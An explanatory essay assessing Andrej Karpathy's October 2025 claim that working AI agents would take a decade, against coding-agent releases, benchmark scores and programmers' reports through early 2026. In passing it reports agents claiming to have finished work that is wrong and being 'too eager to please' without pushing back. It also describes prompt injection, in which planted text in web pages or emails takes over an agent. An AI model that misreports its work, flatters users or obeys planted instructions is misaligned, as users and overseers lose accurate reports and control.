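# AI agent progress in late 2025 and early 2026, measured against the claim that working agents would take a decade

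## The October 2025 claim and the releases that followed

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It acts, observes the result and chooses its next action until it judges that it has met its goal. A chatbot given the same request would write an answer and leave the user to act on it. The argument over agents in late 2025 was mostly about coding agents, which read, write, run and test code. The two most relevant here are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Given a bug report, such an agent searches the project for the faulty code, edits it, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and edits again, perhaps dozens of times, before reporting that it has finished. That report can be wrong, so someone usually has to check the work.

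A language model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, calls it in a loop and controls its input. The choice of harness can change results a good deal. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a set of command-line tasks in two harnesses for the system card of its own model, Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the technical document published alongside a model). GPT-5.2-Codex completed 57.5% of the tasks in a harness called Terminus-2 and 64.7% in OpenAI's own harness.

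The harness also has to work within the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, had a window of 200,000 tokens. Every file the agent opens and every error message it reads takes up space, and a long job will fill the window. Many harnesses then replace the older history with a summary, a step known as compaction, so the agent can continue.

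### What Karpathy said

Many people said that 2025 would be "the year of agents". Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later directed AI at Tesla, thought the industry was over-predicting and said it would be the decade of agents. In the podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, published on 17 October 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would take so long.

Karpathy said that "actually making" agents work would take "about a decade." He suggested thinking of an agent almost like a hired employee or intern, and asking when people would prefer to give it the work. They wouldn't yet, he said, because agents "just don't work." The problems he listed were that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle images, sound and other non-text material well enough, and couldn't operate ordinary programs with a screen, mouse and keyboard. They also lacked continual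 learning, so a user couldn't tell an agent something once and count on it to remember.

Karpathy's list of faults is loose, since he trailed off with "and all this stuff" and gave no measure or date for any item. The episode's title ties the decade to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but in the conversation he tied it to these faults of agents. A minute earlier, he had also said that Claude and Codex were extremely impressive and that he used them every day. So "don't work" must mean that they fall short of the employee standard, not that they are useless.

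Karpathy's fullest explanation was of continual learning. He compared what a model absorbs in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the contents of its context window to working memory. A model asked about a book will give a roughly right answer, and a much better one if the chapter is pasted in. People also fill a kind of context window during the day, but he suggested that during sleep some process distils part of it into the brain. Language models had no such phase and started every session from scratch. Patel wondered whether the ability might emerge if developers trained models across many sessions, perhaps with an external memory to write to, but Karpathy did not find that convincing.

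Patel then asked why Karpathy had said ten years, and not one or fifty. The estimate was not based on a model or dataset. Karpathy said he was drawing on intuition from about 15 years of watching people in the field make predictions and seeing how these turned out. The problems seemed to him tractable but difficult, and he said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

Karpathy has described some of the experience behind his estimate. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. The project was far too early. An untrained agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from, and the field needed large language models before it could build computer-using agents. He considered the craze for game-playing agents premature too. He also once rebuilt a 1989 neural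 network for reading digits and applied 33 years of later algorithms to it, which halved the error. Further gains took ten times the data and much longer training. He concluded that everything has to improve together and that no single advance accounts for most of the progress.

These grounds for caution are reasonable, but they would have applied equally in the year when an attempt at agents finally succeeded. Karpathy also said that the field had gone through two or three "seismic shifts" in his time and that he expected more. He gave one different kind of reason for his longer timelines. He argued that models did badly on code that nobody had written before, as he had just found while building a small chatbot project called nanochat, and that AI research consists of writing such code.

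### Three claims inside one estimate

People who quote the ten-year figure may mean any of three claims. The first is that agents do not meet the employee standard, and the second is that they will need roughly ten years to meet it. The third, which is milder and which Karpathy made before the other two, is that people will work with agents for a decade while the agents keep improving. Six months of new models could seriously weaken the first claim but would barely affect the third.

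A statement about agents in October 2025 can be true of that month and still be outdated by a model released in November. The evidence for that would be people giving an agent work they would otherwise have given to a colleague, and accepting the result without redoing it. Test scores are weaker evidence, because a test problem comes with a written goal and a way to check the answer, and much of an employee's job is supplying those two things.

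One measurement from the period comes close to the employee standard. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model could fully automate entry-level remote research or engineering roles there, given the scaffolding (roughly, the harness) available then or in the near future. None thought it could, although the model had passed most of the thresholds on short tasks. Anthropic added that some respondents thought a sufficiently powerful scaffold would already be enough, which is somewhat at odds with the unanimous answer. The sample was small and drawn only from the developer's employees, and "fully automate" is a stricter bar than Karpathy's, since people supervise interns. Even so, nearly four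 months after the interview, staff with access to the new model did not consider it a replacement for a junior colleague.

The claim about when working agents will arrive is harder to test, because six months of releases can't settle a ten-year forecast. The new models could show only the pace of progress on individual items of Karpathy's list. His forecast covers all the items, so the date depends on the slowest one. A large improvement in coding would barely shift the estimate if agents still forgot everything between sessions, but a working method of continual learning would shift it a lot, even if coding scores didn't improve.

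Computer use, one of the abilities Karpathy said agents lacked, can be checked with a benchmark called OSWorld-Verified. It tests whether an agent can edit documents, browse the web and manage files on a live desktop computer, using mouse and keyboard. Anthropic reports scores of 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already out when Karpathy spoke, 66.3% for Opus 4.5 and 72.7% for Opus 4.6. So "can't do computer use" was too strong if he meant it literally. If he meant that an agent could not be left alone with a computer, the results still supported him in February, when Opus 4.6 failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Scores were rising quickly enough to make ten years look long for computer use, taken alone.

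The mild claim is close to unfalsifiable on this timescale. Engineers are still improving compilers and search engines, which have worked for decades. Agents could meet the employee standard in 2026 and people would still be improving them in 2035. The claim would be false only if developers gave up on agents or had nothing left to improve. If the ten-year estimate means only that this work will continue, it will be right, but it no longer predicts when agents will work.

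### Seven models in twelve weeks

Karpathy's remarks were less than a month old when the releases began. The programmer Simon Willison, writing under his GitHub name, simonw (2025), in *LLM digest*, reckoned that the title of best coding model changed hands four times in November alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held it at the start of the month. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex caught up on 12 November by his dating, Google's Gemini 3 Pro arrived on the 18th, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 followed within the week. (For GPT-5.1-Codex that date is a day early. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on the 12th, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), which opened the model to outside programmers, carries the date of the 13th, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* places the Codex variant in that second release.)

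AI companies made large claims, with some qualifications that later accounts tend to omit. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presented the company's first model trained from the outset to work across several context windows, and reported internal tests in which it had worked on a task for more than 24 hours. The announcement also told developers to review the agent's work before deploying it, and called the model a step "towards becoming a reliable coding partner".

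Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the model the best in the world for coding, agents and computer use. Its testers said that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now within reach. Anthropic also gave the model the take-home exam it gives performance engineering applicants, and within the two-hour limit the model scored higher than any human candidate ever had. The exam covers only part of the employee standard. Anthropic noted that it doesn't test collaboration, communication or the instincts people develop over years, which are a large part of why companies hire people. The price fell to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of what the previous Opus had cost, and this probably mattered as much to working programmers as the exam result.

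OpenAI and Anthropic released four more models in December 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to Sun (2025), and released a version tuned for coding on 18 December (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, its first Opus model with a context window of a million tokens, though only as a trial feature. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as instrumental in creating itself, since the team had used early versions to debug the training run and diagnose test results. OpenAI also said that Codex could now do nearly anything that developers and professionals do on a computer, a line repeated in eWeek's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test.

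Most of these launches led with scores on one or more of three coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 problems in real Python repositories a model can fix, given the code and a description of each problem. Human engineers have confirmed that the problems are solvable. SWE-Bench Pro works the same way but is harder and covers four programming languages, and its makers tried to keep the answers out of training data, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code or setting up a server. OpenAI led its later Codex launches with scores on the two newer tests, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) and TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex for software tasks on paid plans*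 reported those scores.

| Release | Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Scores from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | 73.7% | – | 52.8% | OpenAI |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | – | 58.1% | OpenAI |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 52.0% | 59.3% | Anthropic |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% | – | OpenAI |
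| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | – | 56.4% | 64% | SiliconANGLE |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | – | 65.4% | Anthropic |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 56.8% | 77.3% | TestingCatalog |

These are the developers' own figures, and small differences between rows mean little. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a higher effort setting than GPT-5.1-Codex. Anthropic could not reproduce GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's Terminal-Bench score because OpenAI had not yet opened the model to outside programs, and Anthropic warned that OpenAI had used a different harness. Anthropic also found that a few extra lines of instruction, telling Opus 4.6 to use its tools more and write its own tests first, raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 81.4%. OpenAI's score for the GPT-5 baseline also changed, from 74.9% in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published in August, to 72.8%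 in its November comparison, which used all 500 problems.

Gains on SWE-bench Verified, the most famous benchmark, were less dramatic than the launches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 77.2% before Karpathy's interview with Patel. Opus 4.5 added 3.7 points, fewer than twenty of the 500 problems, and its successor in February added nothing. Scores rose much more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line test, where OpenAI's Codex models went from 52.8% to 77.3% in twelve weeks. A reader who looked at only one of these benchmarks could conclude either that little happened after November or that a great deal did, depending on which one they chose.

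Some early users had trouble noticing the difference. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, spent a weekend using a preview of the model in Claude Code to rework one of his software libraries. Opus 4.5 did most of the work on 20 commits (saved sets of changes) across 39 files in two days. When the preview expired with a few jobs still open, he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He concluded that his ordinary work had failed to show an improvement, not that there was none, and by the end of the month he had made Opus 4.5 his default for code. His weekend is a single case, but it counts against any account in which agents failed before 24 November and worked afterward, because in his experience the older model was already doing the job.

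The makers of all seven models have since released newer ones. Anthropic has moved past Opus 4.8, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* includes a testimonial from a customer who put the newer model in charge of his development machines for a weekend, as a kind of chief of staff. He says it consulted him only on judgment calls. Anthropic chose the testimonial, which describes an agent in the terms Karpathy had used for an employee.

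## The case that coding agents began to work in late 2025

By February 2026 Karpathy had taken back a good part of what he said in October. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 February, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". He thought the change had come that December rather than gradually, as usual. He said the newer models did better work, stayed coherent for longer and could get through large tasks.

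Many programmers came to share this view over the winter, even though scores on SWE-bench Verified had barely moved. Willison (2026) offered an explanation in early January, writing that models can improve in small steps and still cross "an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems come within reach. This makes sense given the time it takes to fix mistakes. Suppose an agent's work needs serious repair one time in three. A programmer may then find it quicker to write everything by hand than to check and fix the agent's work. If the rate falls to one in ten, it is usually better to hand the job over, so a modest improvement in the agent completely changes the programmer's working day.

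### Karpathy's change of mind

In *LLM Coding Notes*, a post on X dated 26 January, Karpathy (2026) reported that in November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. In December agents wrote 80%, and he did the remaining 20% as edits and touch-ups. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he called this the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades of programming, and said that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. He was mainly doing more rather than working faster, taking on projects that had not been worth the effort before and writing code he had lacked the knowledge to write. He still told people to watch the models "like a hawk" on any code they cared about.

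The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports an example Karpathy gave in February. He described a video-analysis dashboard to an agent in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished result. He said this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. Also in February, he proposed the term "agentic engineering" for work in which "you are not writing the code directly 99% of the time", as quoted by Garry's List.

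Karpathy's account got stronger as he retold it. In January he was still making manual edits in a code editor open beside the agents. On a podcast on 20 March, he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Ma 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*). In an interview that spring with the investment firm Sequoia, he said that over the December break the results just came out fine and he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). In the same interview he recalled an agent that had matched customers' payments to their logins by email address, which broke when someone used two addresses. The January post is better evidence of what happened in December, since he wrote it closest to the event and put figures on the change. The models released in February may explain some of the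 difference, but he was probably also overstating the change a little.

That winter Karpathy was running an education startup, Eureka Labs, and did not work for an AI company. He joined Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, so his later statements are those of an employee. One of them, made on 26 November 2026 and reported in Mint's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*, was about a map of the United States that Claude Opus 5.5 had built in seven hours with 45,000 lines of code. The map left out a few states and territories.

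Karpathy does not appear to have publicly revised his ten-year estimate, at least through late 2026. In an October 2026 post, he returned to the gap between what different people see of AI. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* reports that he remembered typing code by hand less than a year earlier. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he also estimated that about 5,000 people had internal access to systems that could do years of expert work in weeks. He wrote that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift".

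Karpathy's two verdicts may conflict less than they seem to. In October 2025 he held agents to the employee standard, and in February he asked only whether a programmer could rely on coding agents. Willison had already separated these standards on 18 October 2025, the day after the interview came out. He agreed that agents able to replace people and learn on the job weren't coming in 2025, but he thought coding agents were "here already" (Willison, in *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*). By Willison's definition, agents worked before any of the releases.

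Karpathy did reverse himself on coding. In October he had told Patel that autocomplete was his "sweet spot" and that he used agents only for some types of code.

### nanochat before and after

His own project nanochat allows a closer comparison. It is a small, complete program for building a ChatGPT-like chatbot, with about 8,000 lines of code, mostly in Python. He released it on 13 October 2025 after a little over a month of work. He had said on X that Claude Code and Codex were "net unhelpful" in writing it, and Patel asked him why.

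Karpathy gave the example of training on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor works out its own corrections to the model, and the program has to combine them at every step. Programmers normally use a component of the PyTorch library for this. Karpathy didn't need it and wrote a shorter routine, but the agents kept trying to get him to use the standard component. They also added error handling he didn't want and called outdated library functions. He could clean up after them, but the result was "not net useful". Explaining what he wanted was also slower than going to the right spot in the code, typing a few letters and letting autocomplete do the rest.

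Agents did help him with two things. They helped with the code that generates a report, which was routine and not critical. They also helped him rewrite the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to. He could tell whether the agent's version was right because he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood.

By March agents were running experiments on nanochat's training code. Karpathy (2026) explained the method in the notes to autoresearch, a project that uses a simplified, single-processor version of nanochat. The agent changes the code, trains a small model for five minutes and checks whether the result has improved. It keeps or discards the change, then tries another. Karpathy writes the agent's instructions in a text file and does not edit the code himself.

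Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that in one two-day run, the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%. Verdent, a software vendor citing VentureBeat, says the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy's own figure for 31 January was 3.04 hours, and he credited many of the improvements up to then to another project, modded-nanogpt. If the two measurements are comparable, most of the time saved between January and March came before the two-day run.

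The change from useless to useful on the same code partly reflects better agents, but Karpathy had also changed the job. In October he wanted an agent to help write unusual code to his own taste, which he could only describe in English. In March the agent started from a working program of about 630 lines and had one number to improve. Only about one experiment in 35 gave an improvement, and each failure used five minutes of computing. Human researchers also run many failed experiments, but a programmer who got usable code once in 35 attempts would give up on the tool. The March task was more like the Rust tokenizer, where agents had already done well in October. A better test would give a March agent the October job and check whether it still tried to put the standard PyTorch component back.

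Some critics said Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for better model designs and settings that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. He replied that the older searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. Kahn notes that AutoML systems tend to choose their changes at random or by evolutionary algorithms. The methods do differ, but unless both are run on the same code, it is hard to say how much of the 11% is due to the language model.

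Even with these reservations, autoresearch weakens Karpathy's argument that agents' trouble with new code pointed to a long timeline. Five months after he made that argument, an agent was finding improvements to a training program he had tuned himself. He predicted that every leading AI company would do the same at scale and called the remaining work "just engineering", though he conceded that the companies' training code is far more complex than his 630 lines. Autoresearch also has no bearing on continual learning or the rest of his list.

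The case is useful because Karpathy is hard to please and gave opposite verdicts on agents for the same project. He complained of bloated code in October, in January and again in the spring. In October the bloat helped make agents a net loss to him, but in January he called them "a net huge improvement" in spite of it. That is good evidence that agents had become a net benefit to an expert who wrote the code and can spot a bad change quickly. It doesn't show how much time an ordinary developer would save, since he never timed himself with and without an agent.

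### Other programmers who noticed

Other experienced programmers reported the same change. LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, calling the November and December releases "the tipping point where AI got really good at generating code". The developer Peter Steinberger said that in about May 2025 he was amazed when some prompts produced code that worked straight away, but now he expected it. Willison told LeadDev that the new models could call tools for hours without getting worse.

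In the short note *November Inflection* (2026), the software-design author Martin Fowler identifies Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code as the turning point. He quotes Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades when he wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, without realising it at the time.

In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he had used coding agents extensively for six to nine months when he noticed "some meaningful jump" around the end of the year. He likens using Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to trying ChatGPT for the first time.

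Reports from former sceptics are harder to dismiss. *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail* (Woolf, 2026) opens by mocking posts that praise agents on the strength of "vague anecdata". Max Woolf started with small programs that collected data about YouTube videos and worked up to rewriting scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, in Rust. In passages that Willison (2026) quoted, Woolf says he tried to break the models with tasks that would have taken him months, and they kept doing them correctly. He calls Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than coding models released just months before. He was still developing the Rust library when he wrote this. Like Karpathy's tokenizer, it can be checked against a trusted Python original, which most large projects don't have.

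Willison has collected more accounts of this kind in *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*. Chris Ashworth, who makes theatre software, had checked in on AI tools for two years and thought them "garbage" each time. In January he used Claude Code to build a polished lighting-design program in a few days. The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software services firm, cleaned up and presented a large data set for a friend, and estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for it. That figure is his own idea of a fair price, not an amount anyone paid, and it covers a product manager, a designer, two engineers and up to six months of work.

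### Enthusiasm, selection and new projects

Excitement certainly influenced these reports. In May, Willison (2026) said in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that he had suffered a short bout of "LLM psychosis" over the holidays. He had used agents to start wildly ambitious projects, including a version of JavaScript written in Python that he later called buggy, slow and insecure. He quietly retired quite a few of them. He kept his main claim but put it more modestly, saying that agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work" and that a programmer could use them daily without spending most of the time fixing stupid mistakes.

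Selection bias is a bigger problem. Willison's collection is named after the conclusion it supports, and a programmer who tries an agent and is unimpressed has little reason to write an essay about it. Some programmers did dissent at the height of the excitement. In January, terabytest asked on the programmers' forum Hacker News for evidence that agents created more value than technical debt, the extra work that badly built code causes later. The thread, *Ask HN*, drew 454 points. Luu, who had used AI fairly heavily since November, wrote in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that agents would do things you would immediately fire a person for. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) describes an agent that kept adding rules of thumb to a parser when there was a principled way to do the job. These users kept working with agents,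 so their complaints don't refute the view that agents had become useful, but they do make "basically work" sound generous.

One Hacker News commenter wrote that they had heard for two years that AI coding was "really good now" and had found each time that it wasn't. By early 2026, they could finally describe a feature to an agent, let it write the code, review the code and send it back with notes. But they were also spending more time on changes from colleagues who had put a request into a coding tool like Claude or Cursor and shipped the result without understanding it well.

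Most of the testimony concerns new or personal projects. Ashworth's program has an audience of three people, and Ford was finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade. Agents may be less useful elsewhere. Lambert himself wrote that models were "way easier to use when building from scratch" than in established code, where a change has to meet the standards of everyone else who works on it. addyo, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, suspected that Karpathy's reversal of proportions might apply less to existing projects.

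The clearest exception is Liquid, an open-source template engine that Tobias Lütke, now Shopify's chief executive, created in 2005. In March Lütke used a variant of autoresearch on it. He proposed 93 commits from about 120 automated experiments, and they made the program 53% faster on its benchmark. Liquid was an established codebase that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. But it had 974 unit tests, small automatic checks that each part still does what it should. Willison thought the work would have been impossible without them, and a lot of old company software has no comparable tests.

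Much of this testimony is also weak evidence that agents meet the employee standard. Ashworth said he would never have had time to write his program, and Karpathy said agents mainly led him to do things he would otherwise have skipped. That is useful, but nobody was going to hire a colleague to do that work. Ford's data set and Lütke's speed-ups are better evidence, because companies do pay people for such jobs.

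### The model, the harness or the holidays

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, but the improvement Lambert felt in Claude Code seemed to come "at least weeks" later. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if a small product change had led to large gains, "real (or perceived)", but he didn't name a specific change.

A change to Claude Code can't be the whole explanation, because people using OpenAI's models also noticed a jump. Steinberger called the step from GPT-5 and 5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive", and Karpathy's threshold in December applied to Codex as well as Claude. Fowler and Willison (in his 4 January post) both place GPT-5.2 in November, but OpenAI released it on 11 December, so anyone who noticed a change in OpenAI's models in mid-December may simply have been using a new model. That doesn't solve Lambert's puzzle, which was about Claude.

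The holidays probably explain more of his delay. Fowler points out that people too busy to experiment during the working year had a couple of weeks to try the new models, and Willison told LeadDev that this was part of the reason for the buzz. The explanation also fits Willison's own experience in November, when he used Opus 4.5 for a weekend and saw no gain over Sonnet 4.5 in his ordinary work. The gain may appear only with larger jobs, and people need free time to think of those. On this account, the models were better from 24 November, but most people noticed late. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, added that users had learned to work with the models better and that the tools around them had improved. Karpathy had described the same learning problem in an earlier post, quoted by Code with Andrea (2026), comparing the new agents to a "powerful alien tool" that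 came with no manual.

Willison credits reinforcement learning for the models' ability to do the larger jobs. In this method, a developer has the model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. He says OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 doing this with code, particularly with the models running in the companies' own harnesses, so the model and the harness improved together. The method suits coding because a computer can check code by running it. In April Karpathy gave the same reason and added that business customers pay well for coding, so the companies put most of their effort there. He contrasted code with writing, which is much harder to score. If Willison and Karpathy are right, the jump in coding is weak evidence about whether agents can do any part of an employee's job that a computer can't check.

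## The case that the ten-year estimate still stands

Someone who defends the ten-year estimate can accept everything programmers reported that winter and still argue that the estimate was about a digital employee, since writing code is only part of what employees do. Karpathy used Patel's own employees as his example when he explained the estimate to him, and people who produce a podcast spend little time writing software. Karpathy also recalled that when colleagues at OpenAI were training agents to play games, he had wanted "something like an accountant" that could do knowledge work.

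Accounting shows why success in coding might not carry over to other work. If an agent files an expense under the wrong heading, no test fails and the books still balance, so the mistake may go unnoticed until an audit.

Karpathy was already using coding agents every day when he made his ten-year estimate, so a defender can say that he never disputed their usefulness. The new models could work longer in one session, but they did not bring continual learning, which may be the slowest item on his list to achieve. *Claude Code #4*, a roundup written the day after Opus 4.6 came out, quotes a user who had often been close to solving a bug when Claude Code compacted its history and resumed "lobotomized".

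### Karpathy's list of faults in January

In his January post about his new way of working, Karpathy also wrote that agents no longer made simple syntax errors but still made "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". Most often, the model made a wrong assumption on his behalf and carried on without checking it. That spring he described an agent that matched payments to logins by email address, which seems to have been this kind of mistake.

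The models also failed to ask for clarification when they were confused, point out inconsistencies, set out trade-offs, or push back when they should have, and they were still a little too eager to please. They overcomplicated things too. The Decoder reported that they left in dead code (code that no longer does anything) and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then cut the code down as soon as he asked.

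Tests catch few of these faults. An agent that misunderstands the request can write working code that does the wrong thing, and any tests it writes will check for that same wrong behavior. Karpathy advised giving agents success criteria instead of instructions and letting them loop until they met the criteria. That works well, but somebody has to know what success would look like. He thought models were much better at filling in blanks than at "grand strategy", and he said talk of agent swarms and of working without a code editor was too much for now.

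The list gives the ten-year estimate only limited support, because companies already hire hasty junior developers and check their work. Karpathy's bar in October was "an employee or an intern", and his January post could be read as saying that agents had nearly met the intern standard in programming. The important difference is that juniors improve. A junior who has been told to delete unused code will usually remember the next week, whereas an agent needs the same instruction in every session unless someone has saved it in a file. The case for ten years therefore depends mostly on continual learning. Better training could probably reduce the other faults, and nothing about them suggests that this would take a decade.

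### Newport and Marcus

The idea that agents should be judged as employees came partly from the companies selling them. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, published in January 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport revisited what their executives had promised a year earlier. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. His product chief, Kevin Weil, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as example tasks, and the head of Salesforce spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

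Newport found that no product had done for other kinds of work what Claude Code and Codex did for programming. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for operating web pages, once spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate site. He concluded that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" the industry had promised.

Newport is right about the promise, but his essay is a weaker guide to the next ten years. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched its Codex agent that May, though he writes that both had become adept at programming "in previous years". One kind of working agent therefore arrived in 2025, and many programmers depended on it within a year. ChatGPT Agent came out in July, so its trouble with the menu may also be weak evidence about the models released from November onward.

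Newport quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, who called agents "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". On 1 January 2025, Marcus had predicted that agents would be hyped all year and remain unreliable "except possibly in very narrow use cases". With five months of the year left, Marcus (2025) judged in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* that he had been right. He cited a test by the company Penrose, in which models' errors compounded as they tracked account balances over a year of real transactions, and a Carnegie Mellon benchmark where agents failed 70% of the time on some tasks.

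His first reason was that language models imitate the words people use in doing a task without understanding the task, so whether they blunder depends on what they happen to imitate. His second was that longer tasks give them more chances to blunder. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step job only about 37% of the time.

The arithmetic of compounding errors is correct, but it assumes the agent can't recover from a mistake. A coding agent often can, because a failed test exposes the mistake and the agent tries again. That may be why the argument has held up poorly for programming but is still reasonable for bookkeeping, where an early error can go unnoticed while later entries build on it.

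Marcus also raised a problem missing from Karpathy's list. Because models act on the text they read, an outsider can plant instructions in a web page or an email and take over an agent that reads it. In one large test Marcus described, attacks on even the most secure system succeeded 1.45% of the time. Few employers would accept that rate in an assistant with access to their bank details.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in spring 2026, Marcus gave that distinction to Claude Code. Leaked source code had shown that the program contained a large block of hand-written rules, with 486 branch points. He took this as proof that progress had come from combining language models with older, rule-based AI, as he had urged for 25 years. He added that Claude Code was still not "perfect, or even close", and that trustworthy AI would also need explicit knowledge, reasoning and models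 of the world.

Marcus has a point about the rules, since the harness affects results. But the rules don't explain the winter's improvement very well. Claude Code had been on sale for months when he called agents a dud, and programmers noticed the improvement after Anthropic put a new model into it. One of his readers commented that companies had surrounded language models with ordinary rules almost from the start. If a model wrapped in rules counts as the hybrid he wanted, then every agent on the market is a hybrid, and his doubts about pure language models no longer apply to any of them.

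Newport wrote that Karpathy "implicitly agreed" with Marcus, but their forecasts differ. Marcus seriously doubted that language models would ever be an adequate basis for agents, so ten more years of the same approach would not be enough. Karpathy thought the approach was sound and the remaining problems solvable. Someone persuaded by Marcus should reject the ten-year estimate as too optimistic.

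### What counts as an agent

Some of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. Willison had avoided the word for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it, and he once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter. In September 2025 he settled on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." This definition requires no particular level of skill and no memory beyond the current session, so a program can meet it and still do its job badly.

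A month later Karpathy said that agents didn't work, and Willison immediately noticed that Karpathy was using "a different definition". The two men could have agreed on every fact about Claude Code that week, including that it wrote useful code and forgot everything afterwards, and still disagreed about whether agents had arrived or were ten years off. Karpathy used the word both ways himself, since he also called Claude and Codex "very early agents".

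OpenAI's definition is vaguer than either. A press pack from its October 2025 developer event, quoted by Willison (2025), described an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". That might include a chatbot that spends ten minutes searching the web, or only a system that works as independently as an employee, depending on how much independence the reader assumes.

Even if the definition were settled, Willison has a separate reason for thinking that agents can't replace staff. He called the idea "science fiction", arguing that only people can take responsibility for what they do and that it makes no sense to put an AI agent on a performance improvement plan. Better memory would not change that. If employees must be accountable, agents are no more likely to qualify in ten years than in two. Karpathy's standard doesn't seem to require accountability, however. He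 asked only whether people would prefer to give the work to an agent, and a manager could answer for that work, as managers already do for interns.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Saying in 2026 that the estimate was never about coding looks like changing the claim after the fact. Karpathy named Claude and Codex, which are coding tools, in the same answer where he said agents were "just not working". He also used their failures on nanochat to argue for longer timelines. If asked that week whether coding agents were part of the problem, he would surely have said yes. By February he thought that part was largely solved, and defenders of the estimate should admit it.

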